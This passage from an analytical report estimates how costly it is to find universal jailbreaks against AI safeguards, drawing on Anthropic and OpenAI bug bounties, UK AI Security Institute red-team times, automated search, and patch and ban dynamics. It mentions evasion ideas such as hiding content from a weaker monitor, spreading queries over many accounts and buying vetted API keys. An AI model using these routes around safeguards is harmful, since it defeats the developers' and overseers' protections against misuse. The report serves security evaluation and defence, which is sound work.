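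The answers that passed were usually less detailed than those of an unguarded ("helpful-only") model. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the average rubric scores of passing answers to the eight questions add up to about 39 points, compared with 56 for the helpful-only model and 35 needed to pass. Anthropic thinks the passing scores were low largely because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, so the scores don't show the most detail they could have gotten.

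Errors by the automatic grader probably had little effect on the outcome. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most users ran it again. Anthropic estimated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

### What one success in 3,700 hours implies

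The simplest way to turn these results into a cost is to assume that every hour of searching has the same small chance of success, whoever does the searching. If a universal jailbreak takes *M* hours to find on average, then the probability of exactly *k* finds in *T* hours is

$$P(k) = \frac{(T/M)^k}{k!}\,e^{-T/M}.$$

One find in 3,700 hours gives a best single estimate for *M* of 3,700 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 660 to 146,000 hours. If *M* were at the lower end, participants would have found between five and six universal jailbreaks on average, and the chance of finding at most one would have been 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of finding at least one would have been 2.5%.

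The 2024 program found no universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives a lower bound, with 95% confidence, of about 1,570 hours (4,720/3) on the average time needed to find one. Across Anthropic's 90% interval for the total hours spent, this bound ranges from 1,080 to 2,470 hours.

The estimates also depend on which successes and which hours are counted.

| Result | Hours searched | Hours per success | 95% confidence |
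|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, one universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Demo, universal and borderline jailbreaks | 3,700 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Demo, all four who passed every level | 3,700 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 |
| Demo, one universal jailbreak, all users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,800 to 395,000 |
| 2024 program, no universal jailbreak | 4,720 | Unknown | At least 1,570 |

The fourth row includes everyone who tried the demo. Anthropic counted 13,960 users, who spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Leaving out people who never passed a level removes nearly two thirds of the hours but none of the successes, so it makes the system look easier to break. Excluding them is reasonable if most were only curious, but it would understate the effort needed by an attacker who has to recruit helpers without knowing which ones have talent.

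These figures are too sparse to show on their own that the 2024 prototype was harder to break than the demo version. If the two had been equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would have turned up in the demo about 44% of the time, because the demo accounted for about 44% of the hours. The prototype probably was harder to break, since its thresholds were so strict that it would have refused nearly half of ordinary traffic.

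### Pooled hours and the winner's hours

The demo suggests that a hundred people working 37 hours each are not equivalent to one person working 3,700 hours, as they would be if the chance of success were the same in every hour. Anthropic estimated that the four people who passed every level each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

Together, they therefore spent about 200 hours, or 5% of the total. The other 335 participants spent about 3,500 hours, an average of a little over 10 each. Most of them probably stopped long before the point at which anyone succeeded. A large total can consist mostly of attempts that were each too short to succeed.

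Finding a jailbreak takes sustained effort by the same person or team. Participants had to learn how the classifiers reacted and improve their methods, and they got little help from strangers doing the same thing. Even people who already had answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth, and they had needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth.

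The pooled total is closest to what a sponsor would pay for if they couldn't tell good jailbreakers from bad ones and had to pay all of them by the hour. At $100 an hour, 3,700 hours would cost $370,000. A sponsor who knew who would succeed would pay for about 50 hours, or $5,000. A sponsor who had a good idea of who was skilled, but couldn't be sure who would succeed, would pay something in between. Paying only for success can also lower the cost, as it did for Anthropic, because the people who fail aren't paid for their time.

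The 50-hour average is probably too low for a typical skilled person. The demo lasted a week, so someone who needed 150 hours could hardly have finished. The four who did finish were also the fastest of 339 participants, so their times give a good idea of how long the best attackers take, but a newly hired expert should expect to need longer.

For a developer worried about jailbreaks becoming public, the time until the first person succeeds may matter more than either figure. In the demo, the first success took more than five days, with hundreds of people searching. More searchers would probably shorten that time, but not below what the fastest of them needs to do the work.

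### Whether paid testers resemble attackers

Some features of these programs made the systems easier to break than they would be in ordinary use. The grader gave feedback once per report for most of the 2024 program, and whenever participants asked in the demo. As Anthropic notes, a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow its instructions, which takes much more time and skill. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, although in ordinary use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as people exploited them.

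The pay probably had the opposite effect. It averaged about $20 an hour in 2024 ($95,000 for 4,720 hours, or $13 to $29 an hour across the confidence interval) and about $15 an hour in the demo ($55,000 for 3,700 hours). People who could charge far more for security work had little financial reason to take part unless they expected to do much better than average. Some would have joined anyway for reputation or interest, especially in the demo, which offered no money for its first two days. But a group with a lot to gain from a weapon could pay much better and employ people full time.

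The four winners who finished the demo were well paid, at about $275 for each hour they worked. Anthropic makes a similar calculation for a later program, in which a top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours of work comes to $520 an hour. That rate applies only to people who succeed. If a skilled person has a one-in-ten chance of earning the full reward with 50 hours of work, the expected pay is $52 an hour.

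The net effect of these biases depends on the attacker. A novice working alone has no grader and can't judge whether an answer about chemistry is right, so the 33 hours that the fastest finisher needed is probably far too low an estimate for a novice. An expert team can judge the answers itself and may have better tools than most volunteers, so a bounty that attracts few top experts will probably overestimate the effort such a team would need.

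One of Anthropic's later tests supports the concern about experts. In a bounty for its two-stage system of exchange classifiers, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an undefended model would. Anthropic reports in the same paper that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The unclaimed top prize therefore showed only that the participants hadn't found one.

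### The 1,700-hour test and its predecessors

That paper, published in 2026, covers bounties for four successive versions of the classifiers. Participants tried to get eight CBRN questions answered and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Against the older pair of input and output classifiers, participants found four jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered at half detail, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against the first exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours.

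The 27 hours are again only the winners' own time, which is much less than the total for all participants. Anthropic reports about 695,000 queries for the older pair but doesn't give the total hours. In its test of the final system, participants sent about 114 queries an hour. At that rate, 695,000 queries would have taken about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 for each universal jailbreak, which is more than 50 times what the finders said they had spent.

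Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries attacking the final system, which put a probe in front of a large classifier. They found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic recorded one high-risk vulnerability (more than five questions answered), which took 30 hours to find.

This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, so by the rule of three, the lower bound on the average time needed to find one is about 580 pooled hours. The bound for the 2024 prototype was 1,570 hours, which is higher only because people searched for longer. If the final system had been exactly as easy to break as the older pair, participants would have found an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and about a third of the time they would have found none.

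Anthropic also notes that the final system's 30 hours is the longest minimum time to a high-risk vulnerability for any of its four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as people find more vulnerabilities, and the older pair had 13 high-risk ones while the final system had only one. With only one, the final system's average is also 30 hours. The two-stage system's five high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours, so by average time the final system looks no harder to break. Anthropic uses the number of vulnerabilities per query as its main measure because the other measures depend more on how much people search.

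Anthropic did improve the incentives between campaigns. For the two-stage and final systems, it raised the top reward to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks and reduced those for narrower ones. It also paid a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an undefended model would give, whereas the 2024 program had paid nothing extra for detail above 50%. Anthropic also showed participants sample questions with their rubrics and found that this improved the reports. These changes should have made the test harder for the safeguards to pass, so the discovery of only one vulnerability in the final system is somewhat stronger evidence of its robustness than the numbers alone would be.

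For all four systems, Anthropic counted queries only from users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, because others might not have been red teaming. Such a filter removes people who were writing essays or code, but it could also remove a careful attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

### Programs with few or no published results

In May 2025, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test an updated version of its classifiers before releasing it. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for universal CBRN jailbreaks and invited people from the 2024 program to return. The program ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. The announcement gives no results. The four universal jailbreaks for the older pair of classifiers may come from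 this program, since that pair also guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 2026 paper doesn't identify the program that produced them.

In its safeguards report that month, Anthropic stated in general terms that its bug bounty and other red teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had fixes available for all of them. It also cautioned that the classifiers it was deploying might be less robust than those in the February demo, because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests.

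OpenAI began with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a program for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI therefore offered two and a half times as much for a single reusable method as for a collection of separate ones, while Anthropic's demo prizes paid twice as much.

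OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same prizes and number of questions, and also required that the jailbreak not trigger OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions from ten to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Halving the number of questions can make success much more likely. A method that works on each question 80% of the time, independently, would answer all ten in 11% of cases and all five in 33%.

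| Program | Task | Top reward | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 | Universal CBRN jailbreak | $25,000 | No separate results, but possibly part of the 2026 paper |
| ChatGPT agent, from July 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | None found |
| GPT-5, from September 2025 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | None found |
| Claude, ongoing in March 2026 | Set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | None in the program rules |
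| GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | Five biology questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | None found |
| GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Predefined biology challenge | $50,000 | None found |

"None found" in the table means that we found no published results, not that participants found no jailbreaks. Participants in OpenAI's programs must sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so they can't report a success themselves. Participants in Anthropic's current program need its permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that the company has already fixed. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since publishing a universal jailbreak would let anyone use it. But a developer could publish the number of participants, the hours they worked and whether anyone claimed the top reward without explaining how any jailbreak works.

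Jailbreakers without an invitation have fewer options at OpenAI. Its public safety bug bounty covers problems such as ways around account restrictions but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The increase applied to both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, even though testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on July 27. Raising the reward for the same model resembles Schechter's rising reward. If nobody had claimed the original $25,000, the increase would suggest that OpenAI was looking for the price at which someone would. If somebody had claimed it, $25,000 would be an upper limit on the cost of breaking the model at that time. Outsiders don't know which happened, so they can't use either reward to estimate what a jailbreak costs.

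## How long expert teams take, and what automation changes

OpenAI apparently hasn't published how long its bounty participants searched, but red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute have also attacked its models, and some of their times are public. They look for universal jailbreaks as their regular work and have attacked systems from most of the leading companies. Because the same team attacks one system after another, its times are easier to compare than those of bounty participants. The institute publishes some of these times, and OpenAI reports others in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model.

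### From ten minutes to seven hours

In the AI Security Institute's best-known result, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold from one system to the next, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The two systems, which the institute doesn't name, came out six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. The attacks had similar success rates, 98% on the first system and 89% on the second.

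However, the 10 minutes include only the time Davies's team took to apply a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours include inventing a new and more complex one. If the public attack had taken three hours to invent, the total time would have risen from 3 hours 10 minutes to seven hours, or only about 2.2-fold. The 40-fold figure was still relevant to attackers at the time, because the first system had a publicly known weakness that anyone could use.

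With only one test of each system, luck could also account for much of the difference. If every minute of searching had the same chance of success, a single seven-hour search would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours, and the ratio between the two systems' averages could be from 1.1 to 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less, because experts learn as they go and because applying a known attack involves little searching. Repeated tests by separate experts would show how much their times vary.

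The increase comes from a comparison of two systems in one domain. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes it as having happened "between model generations", which makes it sound like a trend across the industry.

The times are also for experts, and the AI Security Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the second one. It cautions that a success rate measures how often the model complied, which doesn't show whether a novice could have used the answers.

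### Differences between domains and companies

Davies reported that the same model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the well-known difference between two models. It also explains why a company can truthfully describe a new model as hard to jailbreak the same day people post successful jailbreaks online. The company may be describing its biology safeguards, while the posts may show the model insulting someone.

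The time needed to break safeguards also varies between companies. For biological requests, the institute's experts needed 30 minutes to break one recent model's safeguards and about five hours to break those of another company's model. They needed about 20 minutes for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers of open-weight models have little chance of increasing that time, because an attacker who runs the model can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

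The institute attributes the gains to the effort companies put into safeguards, not to smarter models. Some researchers had hoped that a more capable model would recognize attempts to misuse it. To test this, the institute used data from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). More capable models were slightly more resistant on average, but the difference was far too small to explain a 40-fold rise.

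However, the competition measured success rates against agents, not the time it takes to find a biological jailbreak. The difference within one model is better evidence on this point, since the model is equally capable whichever kind of request it receives, but it doesn't prove that spending caused the difference. The institute also notes that some kinds of misuse resemble few legitimate requests, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many customers. A company could therefore spend the same amount on two domains and get much better protection in one of them.

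Greater capability can even help an attacker. If the main model can process a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't, the attacker can converse in it to hide the content from the monitor.

Cybersecurity is hard to safeguard because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. For example, a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on a set of difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cyber content, so it missed nearly four times as large a share in cyber. The comparison is rough because the examples differed between domains.

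Even in biology, a model may answer some risky questions without any jailbreak. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent pandemics, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models in the same test refused more than 90%. It responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak doesn't measure which risky questions a model answers without one, and those answers can be enough for an attacker who has only a few questions.

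### The 2026 models

The institute's published results for 2026 are about cyber misuse. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including those in which the model worked through a task over many turns. OpenAI updated the safeguards after this test, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

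The institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before its release in July 2026 and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks as the institute reported them, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

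No title or summary of the AI Security Institute's blog posts up to October 2026 gives the time it took to break a later model's safeguards. The institute's September post on GPT-6 Astra is about attacks the model carried out in simulations.

| System | Type of request | Expert time | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes | Public attack the team already knew |
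| Unnamed, six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours | New attack |
| Recent model from one company | Biological | 30 minutes | |
| Recent model from another company | Biological | About 5 hours | |
| A single model | Biological | About 5 hours | |
| The same model | Other harms | 10 minutes | |
| Open-weight model | Not stated | 20 minutes | Attacker runs the model |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Before OpenAI's final updates |
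| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Often a matter of hours | Several rounds, with special access |

The table doesn't show a trend after 2025. For example, the seven-hour figure is for biology and the six-hour figure is for cyber. Measuring a trend would require an exact time for every model, with the same kind of request and the same access.

The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks are more serious because they worked on long tasks. OpenAI says it is less concerned about jailbreaks that work on a single request, because cyberattacks that cause severe harm take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker would grow exponentially. That is true only if the attacker has to restart the task after being blocked. Suppose a task takes 50 exchanges and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. An attacker who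 can retry a blocked exchange needs about 56 attempts on average. An attacker who has to restart after every block needs to start the task about 194 times on average to finish it. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that works on every exchange doesn't need to retry or restart.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol survived one search and not another

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol at about the time of its launch and found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues also found none for GPT-5.5, which the institute had broken in six hours. These results are compatible with the institute's successes, because FAR.AI's searches show only that its own method didn't break the models. People with the institute's skills and access could still break the versions it tested by using another method.

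The two groups' different definitions of a universal jailbreak explain little of the gap between their results. The institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query in the institute's test, so it would easily have passed FAR.AI's 75% threshold if FAR.AI's requests were similarly difficult.

Adaptation probably matters much more. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a human expert who gets blocked can work out why, change the part of the attack that failed and try again. FAR.AI plans to include adaptive methods in future versions.

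The institute's experts could also invent attacks, whereas FAR.AI's expert could only combine the same 67 techniques as the random search. The expert's success rates were high for the same models and domains as the random search's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and didn't find new ones. This skill helps little against a model that resists all 67 techniques.

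OpenAI also let the institute read the reasoning of the classifier that makes the final decision to block an answer, read the exact wording of its policy, and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt as it happened. Ordinary attackers see none of this and have to guess why an attempt failed. Four private red-teaming organizations also saw the classifier's reasoning and labels, over more than a month of testing, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. Such access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so the institute's times underestimate how long an outside attacker would need. OpenAI could measure the difference by having a second, equally skilled team attack the same system with only an ordinary account.

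Finally, the two groups attacked different versions. FAR.AI's results are from the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that the institute reported. Those attacks might have failed if FAR.AI had tried them.

These differences also affect how to read FAR.AI's dollar figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker and calls them optimistic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower bound was $14,200. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a jailbreak that took the institute ten hours would cost $1,000 in labor. An outside attacker couldn't get the same jailbreak for $1,000, because that wouldn't buy the institute's access. But an expert without special access could work for about 140 hours before the labor cost as much as FAR.AI's lower bound. The cheapest attack on GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore cost much less than $14,200, although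 neither test establishes that it does.

### Turning expert hours into computing

Few people can do what the AI Security Institute's red teamers do, and each can attack only one system at a time. A program that does the same work can run on as many computers as its owner can pay for, and someone with no talent for jailbreaking can use it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the institute introduced in February 2026, automates the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

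The discovery cost of an automated attack has three parts. If building the tool costs *B* and its owner uses it on *m* systems, the average cost per system is

$$D = \frac{B}{m} + wh + cq.$$

Here *h* is the hours of human work that each system still needs, *w* is the hourly wage, *q* is the number of queries and *c* is the price per query. Suppose a team spends 500 hours building a tool, at $100 an hour. Each system then takes half an hour of human work and 100,000 queries at 0.2 cents each. The first jailbreak costs $50,250, of which $50,000 is for building the tool. An expert who needs seven hours per system could find a jailbreak by hand for $700, so the team has to attack 112 systems before the tool saves money. But anyone who gets a free copy of the tool pays only $250 for the first jailbreak.

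Automation can therefore cut costs much more for people who copy a tool than for those who build it. It also lets more people attack, since many more have $250 than years of jailbreaking experience. The savings would be smaller if the provider noticed 100,000 suspicious queries and closed the accounts sending them.

A program can also save money by choosing attacks as well as an expert does. On the weaker models, the attacks FAR.AI's red teamer chose worked 12 to 26 times as often as random ones. A program that matched this success rate could reduce the API cost of each jailbreak by a slightly smaller factor, because good candidates pass the early tests and go on to longer ones.

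OpenAI has automated the search on a much larger scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of its own safeguards. (A GPU is the type of processor that runs AI models, and OpenAI counts in units equivalent to Nvidia's A100.) That much computing would take one A100 about 80 years and, at $1 an hour, would cost more than $700,000.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was under 1%. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them.

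A jailbreak with a 10% success rate on long tasks may still get past the safeguards at almost every step. If a typical task took 200 steps and a single block ended it, the jailbreak would have had to get through about 99% of the time at each step to complete 10% of the tasks. On a test of single questions, the same jailbreak could succeed almost every time.

Yet the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks within hours that OpenAI still had to fix. They may have run some of their tests before OpenAI finished its automated search, but the institute expected to find more jailbreaks even after the fixes. At least in this case, a huge amount of computing didn't replace a small amount of expert work, so nobody can convert GPU hours into expert hours at a fixed rate. Experts and automated search may find different weaknesses, and a developer that relies on only one of them will probably overestimate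 the effort needed to break its system.

### Whether expert hours keep their meaning

Automation can reduce the human time an attack takes much more than it reduces the cost. In the example above, an expert working by hand needs seven hours and $700, while someone with a copy of the tool needs half an hour and $250. The safeguard has become 14 times easier to break measured in hours, but 2.8 times easier measured in dollars. If the tool needed no human help, the human time would be zero no matter how much computing it used.

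Better tools can also hide defenders' progress. Davies says that whenever companies have improved their safeguards, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If the team's methods became twice as fast in a year and its times stayed the same, the safeguards would have become twice as hard to break by the old methods, but the published times would show no change.

One remedy would be to attack older systems again with current tools. Suppose a system that took seven hours to break in 2025 takes two in 2026, while a new system takes six. With 2026 methods, the new system takes three times as long to break as the old one, even though the published times would have fallen from seven hours to six. Only the developer could make this test possible, by keeping an unchanged copy of the old model and its safeguards.

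Attackers' tools will probably keep improving, because AI systems can now learn to attack other AI systems. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to do this through self-play, in which a model improves by repeatedly competing against an AI opponent. OpenAI says GPT-Red can use large amounts of computing power to keep improving during training. It is currently best at prompt injection, and OpenAI hasn't claimed that it can replace experts at finding universal jailbreaks.

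Expert hours are still informative about attackers who have experts but no such tools. On its own, though, a figure of six hours could describe either an expert typing prompts all day or a program that ran for a month while an expert occasionally checked on it. To cover attackers who have the tools, a tester would also need to report the queries and computing used, what the team already knew, which tools it started with and how much of the safeguard it could see. Readers could then estimate the resources needed by an attacker who has to build the tools and by one who can download them.

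## What detection, bans and patches add to the cost

Expert hours and API charges are counted only until the attacker has a working jailbreak. To keep using it, the attacker must also avoid detection and replace any accounts the developer closes. These expenses belong to the use cost, *u* in the formula *D* + *nu*. When the developer fixes the weakness, the attacker has to find a new jailbreak and pay the discovery cost *D* again.

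### What a flag sets off

Suppose a customer's jailbreak gets past both classifiers and extracts the mustard recipe from the restaurant's chatbot. If the restaurant saves the chatbot's conversations, a slower, more capable model can check them later and detect the recipe. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report calls this offline monitoring. The monitoring models can outperform the real-time classifiers because they can use more computing when no user is waiting.

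One refusal is poor grounds for closing an account. The final system in Anthropic's 2026 paper refused about one request in 2,000 on ordinary traffic. If refusals fell at random, 39% of users would get at least one in their first 1,000 requests, and only 1.4% would get three or more. But refusals are concentrated in certain kinds of work. A virologist might get dozens, so a rule that closed accounts after three would mostly punish scientists. Someone has to read the conversations or look at the pattern of requests before deciding on a ban.

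An attacker can hide a pattern of requests by spreading them over many accounts. The provider can look for accounts that share a payment card, a network address or unusual wording, and treat them as one user. The attacker then needs a different card and connection for each account, which costs more than a new email address.

Bans also make it more expensive to find vulnerabilities. Red teamers with permission to attack Anthropic's final system sent about 198,000 queries and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the provider closed an outsider's account after every 100 suspicious queries, the same search would use up about 1,980 accounts, costing about $39,600 at $20 each. An attacker could avoid some of this expense by practicing on a different model.

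Identity checks raise the price of an account further. Anthropic exempts some organizations from its real-time classifiers after manually checking that they are legitimate, follow its policies and have good information security. In Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block high-risk cyber work, such as writing exploits, for everyone until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

Exempting vetted customers from the classifiers gives attackers a way around them. If an attacker can buy a vetted customer's API key (the password a program uses to reach the model) for $5,000, the attack costs at most $5,000, however hard the classifiers are to break. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and for jailbreaks sold on black markets.

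Flagged conversations also give the developer examples for retraining its classifiers. Anthropic says that analyzing the misuse it had observed helped it design the cyber safeguards on its most capable models.

### The yearly bill

A simple model shows how repairs and bans add up for an attacker who wants access all year. If each jailbreak costs *D* to discover and lasts *L* days, and the attacker loses *m* accounts that cost *a* each, the yearly cost is

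$$D \times \frac{365}{L} + ma.$$

Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to discover, which is close to FAR.AI's lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developer fixes it after ten days. The attacker needs 36.5 discoveries a year, which cost $511,000. Losing a $20 account every three days adds only about $2,400. If identity checks raise the price of an account to $500, that figure rises to about $61,000.

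The $511,000 depends on two assumptions: that each jailbreak lasts ten days and that each rediscovery costs as much as the first.

| Assumptions | Yearly discovery cost |
|---|---|
| Each jailbreak lasts 10 days and costs $14,000 | $511,000 |
| Each lasts 2 days | $2.6 million |
| Each lasts 90 days | $57,000 |
| Each lasts 10 days, and later ones cost a tenth of the first | $64,000 |
| Each lasts 10 days and costs 5% more than the one before | $1.4 million |

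If a patch blocks one version of a jailbreak but leaves the underlying weakness, later jailbreaks will cost less to develop because the attacker can reuse most of the old method. If each patch removes a whole class of attacks, later jailbreaks will cost more as the easy ones run out. Anthropic expected its system to get stronger over time because training against one kind of jailbreak had also helped against others. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, even though OpenAI was fixing them during that time.

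An attacker who needs access for two weeks would pay $28,000 for two discoveries. One who can wait for somebody else to publish a jailbreak may pay nothing for discovery. Anthropic forecast that, for models under its 2025 safeguards, highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each takes three days to fix, a new one could appear no more than once every 15 to 30 days.

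A patient attacker could save up questions for those days. Anthropic thinks this wouldn't be enough for most novices, who would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months as problems came up. But it isn't sure, since a novice might get a complete plan in a short time and carry it out without further help. Patching does little against that attacker, or against someone who needs only a single exploit.

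Sharing a private jailbreak splits the cost of finding it among its users, but it also makes the developer more likely to learn of it. Any buyer could report it and claim a bounty. Anthropic therefore thinks a jailbreak would stay secret for long only if the seller dealt with a small, select group.

### Learning from one example

How long a jailbreak lasts depends partly on how much a developer can learn from it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers aim to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a system that resists everything from the start. The paper tests the idea on three models with six known jailbreaking strategies.

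In the best method tested, a language model takes one successful example of an attack strategy and writes variations on it for other harmful requests. The developer then trains an input classifier on these variations and on harmless messages. With one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of attacks using altered versions, such as one with a different code, by 93.6%. Training on the examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the method made up to 1,000 attempts at variations per strategy.

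These altered versions were fixed in advance, so the test didn't show what would happen if someone studied the new classifier and tried to get around it. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward. They cautioned that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do great damage.

Anthropic used the same method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red teaming. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic because people invented the later attacks as they went along, but they were working against the old classifier, not the retrained one. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

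Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours, but deploying the new classifier could take days. Anthropic said it could often fix a vulnerability in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. A more fundamental weakness might need a new kind of defense, which could take weeks or months. The yearly-cost example uses ten days, the slow end of what Anthropic considered a quick repair.

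### Patches that miss the next variant

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how much difference it makes whether a patch covers one attack or a family of them. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, each equally likely to turn up next, and every patch stops only the attack that prompted it. Fixing all of them takes an average of

$$100 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{100}\right) \approx 519$$

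discoveries, because most of the later ones are repeats. If the attacks fall into ten equally common families of ten and each patch stops a whole family, about 29 discoveries are enough. A patch that works only half the time doubles either number. Real families won't be equally common, and a large one that testers rarely come across can stay open for a long time. The calculation also requires a finite list of attacks, which a developer can't be sure it has.

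Research on ordinary software suggests that incomplete patches are common. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI agent attacked software patches that had passed their own checks and found a way around them in two runs out of five. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI systems attack and repair programs in turn. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, though the rounds came from continuing sessions and so aren't independent trials. In one round the researchers examined, the attacker read the patch and broke it.

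An attacker can't read a commercial AI model's new classifier and sees only which requests it blocks, so a patched jailbreak should be harder to revive than a patched software exploit. Still, the software results show why a developer shouldn't call a jailbreak fixed just because the original prompt fails.

AI developers have an advantage in how quickly a finished patch reaches users. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon figures on how long organizations take to patch their own systems against software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. A developer that runs its own model can update it for everyone on a platform at once, though other platforms may get the update later. Anthropic put a new biology classifier for Fable 5 on its own platforms on August 6, 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud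 services to follow. If a security patch is delayed in this way, an attacker can switch to a service that doesn't have it yet.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. Testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said that somebody would probably find one eventually.

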